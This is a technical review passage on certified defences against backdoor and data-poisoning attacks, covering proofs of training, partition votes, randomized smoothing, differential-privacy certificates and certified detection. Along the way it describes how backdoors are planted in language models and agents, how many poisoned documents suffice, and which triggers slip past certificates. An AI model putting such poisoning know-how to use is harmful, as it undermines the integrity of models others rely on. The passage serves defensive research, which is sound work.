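A *zero-knowledge proof of training* replaces spot checks with a mathematical proof. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines it as the trainer's proof that a stated algorithm turned the committed dataset into the committed model, without revealing the dataset or the model. As an example of the added time, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a small image network for which the computation took 1.5 seconds and the proof took 16.7 seconds.

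Some proofs with a similar name are easier to compute but establish much less. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that the committed weights reach a claimed score on a public set of text sequences. A backdoored model can pass this check just as it passes an ordinary accuracy test.

### What a record proves about backdoors

Even a perfect record of training excludes only some ways of planting a backdoor.

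| How the attacker plants the backdoor | Would a fully checked record expose it? |
|---|---|
| Edits the weights after training | Yes |
| Trains on undeclared examples | Yes |
| Chooses the seed or the order of the examples | No, unless somebody else chose them |
| Hides the backdoor in the declared code | No, unless somebody finds it by reading the code |
| Poisons the data before the commitment | No |

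The last row covers the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues. If those documents are in the dataset when the trainer commits to it, honest training will install the backdoor and every check will pass. Verification still forces an attacker who would otherwise have edited the weights to use a weaker method, because Kaneko's theorem limits what poisoned labels can hide.

A record can also help after an attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer commits to the data and weights. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on them, with a proof that the result is correct. If someone finds a suspicious phrase, an auditor could ask how many training documents contain it, and the trainer could not delete those documents first or lie about the number.

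Jia and colleagues note that a training method with certified robustness does not protect a client if the trainer can ignore it. A checked training record can show that the trainer used the method, and the certificate then limits what poisoned examples in the declared data could have done.

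## How a certificate against unknown triggers is computed

A certificate against backdoors has to cover two changes at once, because the attacker alters the training data and later also the input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calls the property it must prove *joint robustness*. Let J(S, x) be the label that input x gets from a model trained on dataset S. The procedure J is (R, ρ)-robust at S and x if

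J(S′, x′) = J(S, x)

for every dataset S′ that differs from S by at most R changes and every input x′ within distance ρ of x. R is the attacker's poisoning budget, and ρ limits the size of the trigger. With R = 0 the definition covers only changes to the input, and with ρ = 0 only poisoned training data.

The proof has to hold for every pair (S′, x′) within the budget, so it doesn't matter when the attacker picks the trigger. It still holds if the attacker reads the defender's code and the clean dataset, designs the poison for one photograph, and computes a new trigger for the next.

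Each certificate applies to one input, so researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose certificates reach a given budget. This measure is conservative because it assumes the attacker can poison the data differently for each test input, while a real attacker has to use the same poisoned dataset against all of them.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

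The easiest certificate to compute covers only poisoned data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give each input the label that gets the most votes from the k models.

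The defender assigns each example to a part based on that example alone, so adding or removing one example changes only one part. The defender also sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random seed, so an unchanged part always produces the same model. Adding or removing one example can therefore change at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models cast 70 votes for the leading label, 20 for the runner-up and 10 for other labels. The attacker does best by switching votes from the leader to the runner-up, and each switch cuts the lead of 50 by two. The count is 46 to 44 after 24 switches and 45 to 45 after 25. The defender can therefore certify 25 changed votes if ties go to the leader and 24 if they go to the runner-up.

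A change here means one insertion or deletion. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the new version may be assigned to a different part. A certificate for 24 changes therefore covers 24 inserted images but only 12 altered ones.

Levine and Feizi's method needs no secrecy, and neither does Hanneke and colleagues' learner, which also votes over blocks of data. The learner's guarantee is an average over random targets, while Levine and Feizi's applies to each individual input and requires no assumption about where the data came from.

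The number of parts involves a trade-off, as their results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs show.

| Dataset | Parts | Training images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
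| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2 changes, so certifying against many changes requires splitting the training set into many parts, which leaves each model with fewer examples. Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on 20 images each still produce a good vote. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 makes the models too weak and lowers both the accuracy and the certificate. Nine changes are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

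Certificates are larger if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and the defender divides only the labels among the models. With the CIFAR-10 labels divided into 1,000 parts, this version certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels, with 89.0% accuracy.

Counting votes can also underestimate robustness, because one poisoned example may not be enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) presents a way to calculate exactly how many changed labels a sufficiently wide network can withstand. When the individual models were robust, a vote among a few gave stronger guarantees than a vote among many.

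### Protecting each vote from the trigger

The partition vote assumes that the attacker does not change the input, but a trigger changes it for all k models, including those trained on clean parts. The defender can still compute a certificate for the input with the trigger, but this proves only that clean training would have given that input the same label, which may be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore states that such votes protect against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger does not work on models trained without poisoned data.

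An attacker can violate this assumption by building the trigger from features that models trained on clean data also use. In an attack on malware detectors, the attacker finds the program features that most influence the detector, then sets them to harmless-looking values in some of the training files and later in the malware.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) splits the data and trains the models as before, then adds a check of whether any change to the input within the trigger budget could alter each model's vote. Existing tools can do this check. One type calculates, layer by layer, the highest and lowest value each unit can take for any permitted input. If the range of final outputs allows only one label, the vote is certified.

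Let N₁ be the number of certified votes for the leading label, N₂ the number for its rival, and N₃ the number of votes the tool could not certify. If ties favour the leader, the number of changes to the training data that the defender can certify is

(N₁ − N₂ − N₃)/2, rounded down.

In the 70-to-20 example, suppose the tool certifies 60 of the leader's votes, 15 of the runner-up's and all 10 of the others. A trigger might give the runner-up all 15 uncertified votes, making the count 60 to 30. The attacker can then poison 15 further models before the leader loses, compared with 25 when the input was fixed. Each uncertified vote for the leader reduces the certificate by one change.

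Zhang and colleagues take the rival to be the label with the second most votes overall. The argument requires the rival to be the label with the most certified votes, since uncertified votes could go to any label. In this example, the two labels are the same.

The tools may fail to certify a vote that no trigger could change, which makes the certificate smaller than it could be but still valid. As with certificates for poisoned data alone, the defender can compute this one from data that already contain poison and an input that already carries the trigger.

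Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on pictures of aeroplanes and birds, where 0.2% of the training images contained a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, and on malware, where 0.1% of the training files had up to three altered features. An attack on a certified defence succeeds only if the defence gives a wrong answer with a certificate that covers the amount of poison.

| Test | Attack succeeds | Correct despite the trigger | No certified answer | Correct on clean inputs |
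|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, no defence | 95.5% | 4.5% | – | 89.7% |
| Pictures, partition vote alone | 6.2% | 24.6% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Pictures, PECAN | 0.9% | 22.9% | 77.3% | 69.6% |
| Malware, no defence | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Malware, partition vote alone | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| Malware, PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |

The partition vote alone still let a third of the malware through, so the check on each model matters. But the check also meant that PECAN gave no certified answer for 56% of clean test files, which a company would have to examine some other way. On MNIST, the setting that worked best for patches effectively switched the check off, and PECAN and the partition vote gave identical results.

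Another design divides the features instead of the examples. In feature partition aggregation, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, each model uses all the training examples but only a few of their features, so a small fixed trigger reaches only a few models, in training and afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' malware test, this method let through 0.7% of the malware and classified 76.4% of clean files correctly, better than PECAN on both counts. It was useless on the pictures, where each model used four pixels. The method also doesn't cover changed labels, inserted examples, or patches that move from image to image.

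### Voting over noisy copies of the input

Analyzing the internals of every network is slow. Zhang and colleagues report that one of the stronger tools would need 42 minutes to certify one small photograph for 100 ResNets, a common type of network. Randomized smoothing, the method behind Goldwasser and colleagues' evaluation-time repair, only requires running the model on noisy copies of the input. For a classifier, the defender returns the label that the model gives to the most copies.

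Suppose there are two labels, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label. A trigger of size ρ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by ρ/σ standard deviations. To certify the label, the defender has to know how much such a shift could lower p in the worst case.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, gives the answer. The worst possible model separates the labels by a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The problem then has only one dimension. The leading label wins whenever a standard normal draw is below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that such a draw is below z, and the trigger moves the draw towards the boundary by ρ/σ. The leading label's new probability is

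Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as ρ < σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.95, the certificate covers every trigger smaller than about 1.64σ. Real models have more complicated boundaries, but none can lose more votes than this.

The defender doesn't know p and has to estimate a lower limit for it by sampling. If 135 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.95 with 99.9% confidence. The certificate grows slowly as copies are added, reaching only about 3.2σ at this confidence level even if 10,000 copies agree. A certificate computed by sampling has a small chance of being wrong, unlike those from the partition vote and PECAN.

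### Adding noise to the training data

To extend smoothing to backdoors, the defender can treat training and prediction as one function that takes the training set and the test input. Each noisy copy then has noise added to both, so the defender has to train a new model for every copy.

In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) tried this on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with every pixel either black or white. They trained 10,000 small networks, each on a noisy copy of the same 100 images in which they had switched each pixel and label with probability 0.1. They added the same kind of noise to the test image.

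Wang and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 36% of test images if the attacker changed at most two of the 79,284 training pixels, training labels and test pixels combined. Even with a one-pixel trigger, the standard attack needs three changes: one to the pixel in a training image, one to that image's label and one to the test image. They concluded that the method was possible in theory but that existing smoothing techniques had "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

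*RAB*, from the same year, describes a similar method that adds Gaussian or uniform noise to the training images. The defender trains many models on noisy versions of the data, and the models vote. The budget limits the total size of the patterns that the attacker adds to training images, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared sizes. A pattern of size s in r images uses s√r of the budget, so a pattern of size 0.2 in 100 images uses 2.

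RAB's guarantee is weaker than joint robustness. It proves that a model trained on the poisoned data and a model trained on the same data without the trigger patterns give the same label to an input that carries the trigger. The second dataset keeps any labels that the attacker changed, so the certificate shows only that adding the patterns to the training images did not affect the prediction. It does not help if the trigger would fool a cleanly trained model.

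The budgets were small here too. Levine and Feizi report that RAB's largest certificate for a set of 13,007 images of two digits allowed a distortion of 2 pixels over the whole training set. If turning a pixel from black to white counts as a change of size 1, that is no more than adding the pattern of size 0.2 to 100 images. For simple classifiers that label an input by its most similar training examples, RAB can compute the effect of the noise exactly, without training thousands of models.

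*BagFlip*, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published before PECAN, also certifies joint changes by adding noise to the training data, but the noise it needs can make classifiers inaccurate on harder tasks. It could randomly change 20% of pixel values on MNIST, but the researchers had to reduce this to 5% on CIFAR-10 and the malware data to keep the classifier accurate, which made the certificates poor.

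On MNIST, against triggers that change a single feature, PECAN with 1,200 parts certified more images than BagFlip as long as the attacker altered at most 0.42% of the training data, or about 250 images. With 3,000 parts, PECAN did better at every amount of poison tested. BagFlip needed eight hours to prepare a table for its certificates, whereas PECAN's come from the short formula above.

### Certificates from differential privacy

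Adding noise to the training data protects against poisoning but greatly reduces accuracy, and splitting the data into parts does not protect the input. The defender can instead split the training data and add noise to the input. *Differential privacy* provides one way to combine the guarantees of the two methods.

Differential privacy was developed for publishing statistics about people without revealing whether any particular person's record is in the data. A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two inputs X and X′ that count as neighbours and any event B,

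P(M(X′) is in B) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X) is in B) + δ.

For privacy, neighbours are usually datasets that differ in one person's record, but for a certificate they are any two inputs to the procedure such that the attacker can change one into the other within its budget, for example a clean dataset and a poisoned one. B is the event that the procedure outputs the wrong label.

With Gaussian noise on the input and a trigger of size σ, the inequality holds for many pairs of ε and δ. In the table's example, there are two labels, and the rival label gets 5% of the votes on the clean input. The table shows the bound that each of three pairs gives on the rival's share when the input carries the trigger.

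| ε | δ | Rival's share with the trigger is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.127 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 39% |

All three limits are below half, so any one of them proves that the label is safe. The second is much tighter than the others, within half a percentage point of the exact worst case from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The best pair depends on the votes and the size of the trigger, so a defender who keeps only one pair loses part of the certificate.

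The *privacy profile* is a function δ(ε) that gives, for each ε, the smallest δ for which the inequality holds. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* proves that the best bound from the whole profile is as good as the one from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so using profiles does not weaken the defender's certificate.

Profiles are also practical when several random steps follow one another. For each step, the defender measures how strongly each possible outcome favours one of the two neighbouring inputs over the other, using the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probabilities under the two inputs. These logarithms add up over independent steps, and existing differential privacy software can calculate the distribution of their sum even if the steps use quite different kinds of randomness. With more than two labels, the defender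 calculates a lower limit for the leading label's share and an upper limit for the strongest rival's, and checks that the lower limit is larger.

### Partitions plus noise

We can directly write down the profile of a defence that combines a partition vote with noisy inputs. As before, the defence splits the training data into N parts and trains one model on each. For each vote, it picks one of the N models at random and runs it on a fresh noisy copy of the input. Its final answer is the label that this procedure is most likely to produce.

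Suppose the attacker makes R changes, each affecting one part. With probability at most R/N, the draw picks a poisoned model, which may behave in any way at all. Otherwise it picks a clean model, and the trigger can only exploit the noisy input. If δ_b(ε) is the profile of the input noise, the profile of the whole procedure is therefore

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

With N = 100, R = 10 and a trigger of size σ, for which δ_b(1) = 0.127, the combined profile at ε = 1 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.127, or about 0.214. If the rival had 5% of the votes before the attack, it has at most 0.05 × e + 0.214, or about 35%, afterwards. So the label is safe against an attack that combines 10 changes to the training data with a trigger of size σ.

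We can also ask for the largest trigger that the defender can certify for a given R. Suppose the leading label starts with p = 0.95 and the attacker makes 40 changes. Think of the votes as 100 units, one for each model, with 95 for the leader and 5 for the rival. The attacker controls 40 models and gives all their votes to the rival. In the worst case, the 5 units that already went to the rival came from the other 60 models, which gave the leader 55 of their 60 units, or 91.7%. The leader now needs more than 50 of those 60, or 83.3%, to keep its majority. Gaussian noise guarantees this if the trigger moves the input by less than

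Φ⁻¹(0.917) − Φ⁻¹(0.833) = 1.383 − 0.967 = 0.416

standard deviations. The same calculation for other values of R, writing q for the clean share 1 − R/N, gives a limit of

σ · [Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/q) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2q))].

| Changes to the training data (R) | Largest certified trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64σ |
| 10 | 1.45σ |
| 20 | 1.22σ |
| 30 | 0.90σ |
| 40 | 0.42σ |
| 45 | 0 |

With no poisoned data, the limit on the trigger's size is the ordinary one for randomized smoothing. At 45 changes, the attacker can produce a tie without any trigger, and the certificate for a partition vote of 95 to 5 fails at the same point. Between zero and 45 changes, the defender gets a joint certificate covering both the poisoned data and the trigger, and the first few poisoned examples lower the limit only slightly. An altered example that moves to another part affects two models, so the defender has to count it as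 two changes.

This method also takes less computation than adding noise to the training data. The defender trains the 100 models once and can then run them on as many noisy inputs as needed, for any number of users. In the experiments, the researchers added the same amount of noise to the training images as to the inputs, so that the models learned to handle noisy images. This was part of ordinary training, and the proof does not depend on it.

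### Noise during training

The defender can instead put randomness into the training procedure. DP-SGD, a widely used private version of gradient descent, trains in many small updates. Each update uses a random batch of examples, clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. An attacker who changes R examples can shift an update by at most R times that length, and only when the batch includes them.

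In the MNIST experiments, each example entered a batch with probability 128/60,000, and the noise had a standard deviation of three clipped lengths. The researchers observed that a random batch with these settings behaves almost like a full batch with much larger noise, here 3 ÷ (128/60,000), or about 1,406 clipped lengths. Over the 3,750 updates in eight passes through the data, one changed example shifts the outcome by roughly √3,750/1,406, or 0.044 standard deviations.

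With two labels and p = 0.95, the total shift has to stay below 1.64 standard deviations. That permits 37 changes to the training data if the input stays the same. If the defender also adds noise to the input, the shifts from poison and trigger combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

(0.044R)² + (ρ/σ)² < 1.64².

At R = 20 the largest certified trigger is about 1.40σ, and at R = 30 it is about 1.00σ. Both are slightly larger than the limits for 100 parts, but the certificate reaches zero sooner. This comparison assumes the methods have the same p, which would rarely happen on the same image.

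The full calculation does not need the approximation. It checks each of the R + 1 ways to divide R changes into additions and deletions. The paper proves that these cases together give the best certificate available to a defender who uses only the noisy updates and the votes. Estimating p takes more work here because each vote comes from a separate training run. Certifying p = 0.95 with 99.9% confidence takes at least 135 complete runs, though the same models can be used for many inputs.

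The experiments in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. On poisoned data alone, privacy profiles gave higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than an earlier analysis by Liu and colleagues. That analysis also erred by not letting the possible shift grow with the number of changed examples.

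The researchers then computed joint certificates for triggers of several sizes, using votes over 100 parts and 10 passes of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, and votes over 100 or 130 parts and 8 passes on MNIST. No earlier method had certified these combinations.

They also certified MNIST models against an attacker who may alter R training images only slightly. If the defender adds noise to the training images, slight alterations often disappear in it. When each alteration is as large as the noise's standard deviation, the values of δ in the profile shrink to at most 38% of their values for completely replaced images, and when it is a tenth as large, they shrink to 4%. The trigger in this test had a size of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a fifth of the change needed to turn one pixel from black to white, so these certificates cover only faint triggers, not a visible patch.

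### Other recent certificates

Some methods use neither voting among an ensemble of models nor noise. PECAN applies layer-by-layer limits to inputs, and *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) extends them to the training procedure. The defender tracks the highest and lowest possible value of each quantity through every training step and then through the prediction. The resulting certificate has no chance of error.

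*CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) adapts certificates to language tasks using randomized smoothing. Gosch and colleagues (2026) certify networks that learn from graphs, where an attacker may alter the links between examples as well as the labels. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) certifies detection, inspecting a trained classifier using a small set of clean examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is easier than their own task, because detection only requires finding a backdoor, not giving the right label despite it.

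*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) gives the most general certificate so far. It lets the defender set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the size of the changes to their features and labels, and the size of the trigger. The defence trains on random subsets of the data and can add noise to features, labels and test inputs in any combination.

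Rose and Oprea use *f-divergences*, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. The quantity behind a privacy profile belongs to this family, and several earlier certificates are exact special cases of the new one. They also computed the first certificates for random subsets combined with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise, against attackers who can make limited changes to the features of training examples. A defender can therefore choose the noise to suit the expected attack without deriving a new proof for each choice.

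## What a certificate does not cover

A joint certificate starts from the defender's training data, which may contain poison, and an input that may carry a trigger. It proves that any other training data and input within the budget would have led to the same label. If the attacker stayed within the budget, those include the clean data and clean input.

### Certified labels can be wrong

A classifier trained on clean data still makes mistakes, and those mistakes can be certified too. If nearly all the models in a vote label a blurred cat "dog", that label gets a large certificate. In Zhang and colleagues' malware test, PECAN certified its answers for about 32% of the files carrying the trigger, and about 7% of those answers were wrong. If the attack was within the budget, PECAN would have made the same mistakes without the attack.

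A certified label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, which counts only the certified labels that are correct. They can do this because they know the true labels of their test inputs, but a user with a new input does not know its true label. The defender can still measure ordinary accuracy separately, on trusted examples. The certificate then serves only to rule out the attacker as the cause of an error.

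Researchers usually compute certified accuracy from clean data, but a defender whose data already contain poison gets smaller certificates. Suppose 100 models trained on clean data vote 70 to 20 for a label, with ties going to the leader, so the label can withstand 25 changes. An attacker who makes 15 changes can cut the vote to 55 to 35. The label stays the same, but its certificate now covers only 10 changes, so the defender can no longer prove that the attack left the label unchanged. To have a certificate for 15 changes after such an attack, the defender would have needed one for 30 on clean data.

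### Budgets and real attacks

The poisoning budget is a number of training examples, so it can be compared with the number an attack needs. The best-known figure for language models comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, who found that about 250 documents were enough for an attack at every model size they tested.

They found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Their backdoors triggered simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish or switching from English to German. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training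 survive the later stages that produce a finished assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for agents, which are models that carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training and kept all later stages clean. The backdoors survived and were stronger in larger models. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on more than 90% of prompts containing the most effective trigger. With a different trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4% in a single training run. A more complicated behaviour may therefore need far more than 250 documents.

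Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training collection. At that rate, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The researchers consider this feasible with automated commenting.

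*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes an attack that altered 2,000 of the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet-1K. Trigger patterns could then push a picture into any of the 1,000 classes, with an average success rate of 80%.

Levine and Feizi's partition vote certified its predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine changes to the training set. To certify against c changes, the vote needs at least 2c + 1 parts, and with exactly that many, all the models must agree. Altering a training image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

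| Attack | Changes to the training data | Parts needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a phrase (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | 501 |
| Agent backdoor, 1.4% success (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 5,001 |
| Any of 1,000 image classes (Schneider and colleagues) | 4,000 | 8,001 |

With 8,001 parts, each model would have about 160 images to learn 1,000 classes from. Souly and colleagues' largest training set had 260 billion tokens, so each of 501 models would get about 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a 26-million-parameter model, one five-hundredth the size of the model they trained on the whole set.

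The near-constant figure also partly helps defenders. If the number of documents an attack needs stays the same while datasets grow, the number of parts can stay the same too, and each model gets more data. But a determined attacker could place more than 250 documents. At the estimated rate, attempts on a million pages would place about 1,300, and certifying against those would take more than 2,600 parts.

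### Triggers that are not small changes

The budget for the trigger is usually a distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all the pixel values. Schneider and colleagues' patch is a black-and-white grid of 1,920 pixels, or 3.8% of the picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the patch covers a mid-grey area, it changes each pixel's three colour values by 0.5, giving a total distance of about 38.

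Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 and a 95% vote certifies against triggers smaller than 0.82, which is less than the distance for changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all agree, the certified radius is only about 3.2σ, so covering the patch would take noise with a standard deviation of about 12. That is 12 times the whole range of pixel values and would make any picture unrecognisable. Some certificates count altered features instead of measuring distance, which suits small patches and malware better.

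Text has no obvious equivalent of this distance. A defender can count replaced words, but inserting a phrase moves every word after it, and a writing-style trigger may change most words.

Other triggers occur in inputs that nobody has altered. If a model misbehaves whenever its input contains a date after a certain day, ordinary inputs will eventually trigger the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name as the trigger, and the user's own request supplied the path. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents.

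A certificate that covers only limited changes to the input gives no protection when the trigger is something the input already contains, such as a date or file path, because the attacker changes nothing. A certificate against poisoned training data still covers these triggers, since it holds for any input. It must allow for at least as many poisoned examples as the attacker used.

### When somebody else trains the model

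A certificate against poisoned data applies only if the defender ran the training procedure analysed in the proof. It does not cover a model that an attacker trained or edited. A supplier can plant backdoors that are hard to detect even with unlimited computing power.

A certified procedure can have the same gap. The experiments in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and the budget counts only changes to the later training data. If the starting network had contained a backdoor, training on clean data could have preserved it, and the certificate could have held for the attacker's label.

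A buyer can still apply smoothing to a supplied model, but a supplier can defeat it by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of an input. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), citing Schneider and colleagues, add that an attacker can also defeat smoothing by poisoning an honest trainer's data.

Schneider and colleagues argue that defences against small adversarial changes cannot stop their attack, because their triggers are not changes of that kind. They did not test smoothing, but they tested four other defences, and none lowered the attack's success by more than 10 percentage points. Removing the backdoor completely by retraining took about 40% of the clean training set, or more than 500,000 images.

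The argument about smoothing is still sound for a patch this large. Moderate noise leaves the patch visible, so the classifier gives most noisy copies of the picture the attacker's label. Smoothing then returns that label and may certify it, since the certificate covers only small changes to a picture that already has the patch. This is consistent with the smoothing theorem, whose guarantee does not extend to a clean picture 38 units away.

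A joint certificate also covers the training data, but a buyer still needs evidence that the supplier followed the certified procedure.

### Cost and scale

With noisy training, certifying a 95% vote at 99.9% confidence takes at least 135 complete training runs. That confidence applies to each input separately, so about ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the standard remedy of dividing the permitted error among the inputs. For 1,000 inputs, this lowers the permitted error for each from one in a thousand to one in a million and doubles the minimum number of runs to 270.

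*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* acknowledges the computation required and the loss of accuracy. It says that a defender can compute certificates in advance and on many machines at once, and that better training methods should reduce the loss of accuracy. It used between 100 and 200 parts for partition votes, which limits those certificates to 50 to 100 changes. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences almost never report computing time or memory, which makes it difficult to compare computing requirements across the field.

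These joint certificates cover only the small images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. *CROWD* extends smoothing to language tasks, but a certificate applies to a single label, and a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens. A certificate for the whole answer would have to cover every token.

### Certified detection

A certified detector guarantees an alarm if the attack meets certain conditions, but it doesn't guarantee the label of any input. The earliest example, *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), inspects a finished classifier whose training the attacker may have controlled completely. The defender needs only a small set of clean examples.

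The detector exploits two properties that attackers often want, a small trigger and one that still works when the picture is noisy. If a picture with the trigger keeps the attacker's label under noise, and the trigger is small, then many noisy versions of the picture *without* the trigger will get that label too. The defender looks for this spillover as follows:

1. Take one correctly classified example from each class and run the classifier on many noisy copies of it.
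2. Work out what share of the copies gets each label, average these shares over the examples, and record the largest average as the classifier's score.
3. Train up to 100 clean models on the small clean set and calculate their scores in the same way.
4. Raise an alarm if the suspect classifier scores higher than nearly all of them. With 100 clean models and a 5% significance level, it must beat at least 95.

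Let s be the score that triggers the alarm, and let π be the share of noisy copies that get the attacker's label when the trigger is present, taking the example where this share is lowest. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if the trigger is smaller than

σ · [Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)].

The Neyman–Pearson argument behind the smoothing certificate also applies in the other direction. Removing the trigger shifts the noisy copies, but the attacker's share of them can't fall from π to below s unless the shift is long enough. With s = 0.3 and π = 0.95, the shift must exceed 2.17σ. If the trigger fails under noise half the time, so that π = 0.5, the limit drops to 0.52σ.

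The defender can't check this condition because they don't know the trigger. If there is no alarm, the classifier may be clean, or it may have a backdoor that doesn't meet the condition. A certificate for a prediction is easier to use because the defender can calculate it from the votes.

Xiang and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers and compared how many the detector caught with how many it was guaranteed to catch.

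| Trigger | Dataset | Caught | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint random pattern | Traffic signs | 100% | 98% |
| Faint random pattern | TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% |
| Chessboard pattern | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |
| Small square | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 25% |
| Small square | Traffic signs | 90% | 15% |

The guarantee is weak for the squares because they change the picture too much. The researchers got these results by discarding the highest 20% of the clean models' scores, which lowers the alarm threshold but causes more false alarms. In the CIFAR-10 tests with chessboards and squares, the detector wrongly flagged 25% of clean classifiers, close to the theoretical limit of 24% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) for a large number of clean models. The limit assumes that models trained on the small clean set tend to score higher than clean models trained on more data, which was true in the experiments.

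The guarantee applies only to backdoors with one trigger and one target class, so it does not cover Schneider and colleagues' attack. It also does not cover WaNet, which warps each image slightly, because noise easily destroys the warp's effect. Xiang and colleagues reply that such fragile triggers are easy to disable. When they took a majority vote over noisy copies of each input, WaNet's success rate fell quickly with almost no loss of accuracy. They suggest that detection and robust prediction could eventually cover all attacks, with detection catching strong triggers and robust prediction disabling weak ones, but neither method yet stops a large trigger that resists noise.

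*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training examples. The defender briefly trains a model on the suspect data, adds noise to each example, and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. They tend to change less for poisoned examples, because the trigger keeps the prediction stable. The defender flags examples for which the change is below a threshold set with clean data. Lin and colleagues derive a condition under which the method is certain to find poisoned examples, and a bound on false alarms. They tested the method on five image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

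Their method assumes that the defender trains the model honestly, has some clean examples, and faces a single trigger. The preliminary model must also have learned the backdoor. But the method works on data in which some classes are much rarer than others. Attacks using the same number of poisoned examples succeeded more often on such data, so the number an attacker needs depends on the dataset. Other detectors did worse on such data. One that looks for clusters of suspicious examples found 62% of the poisoned examples when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and 0.1% when it was 200 times the size.

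### Certificates as lower bounds

Defenders can answer complaints about small budgets by pointing out that a certificate is a lower bound, so a defence may withstand far more than anyone can prove. For example, CBD caught 90% of the backdoored traffic-sign classifiers with square triggers but could guarantee detection of only 15%.

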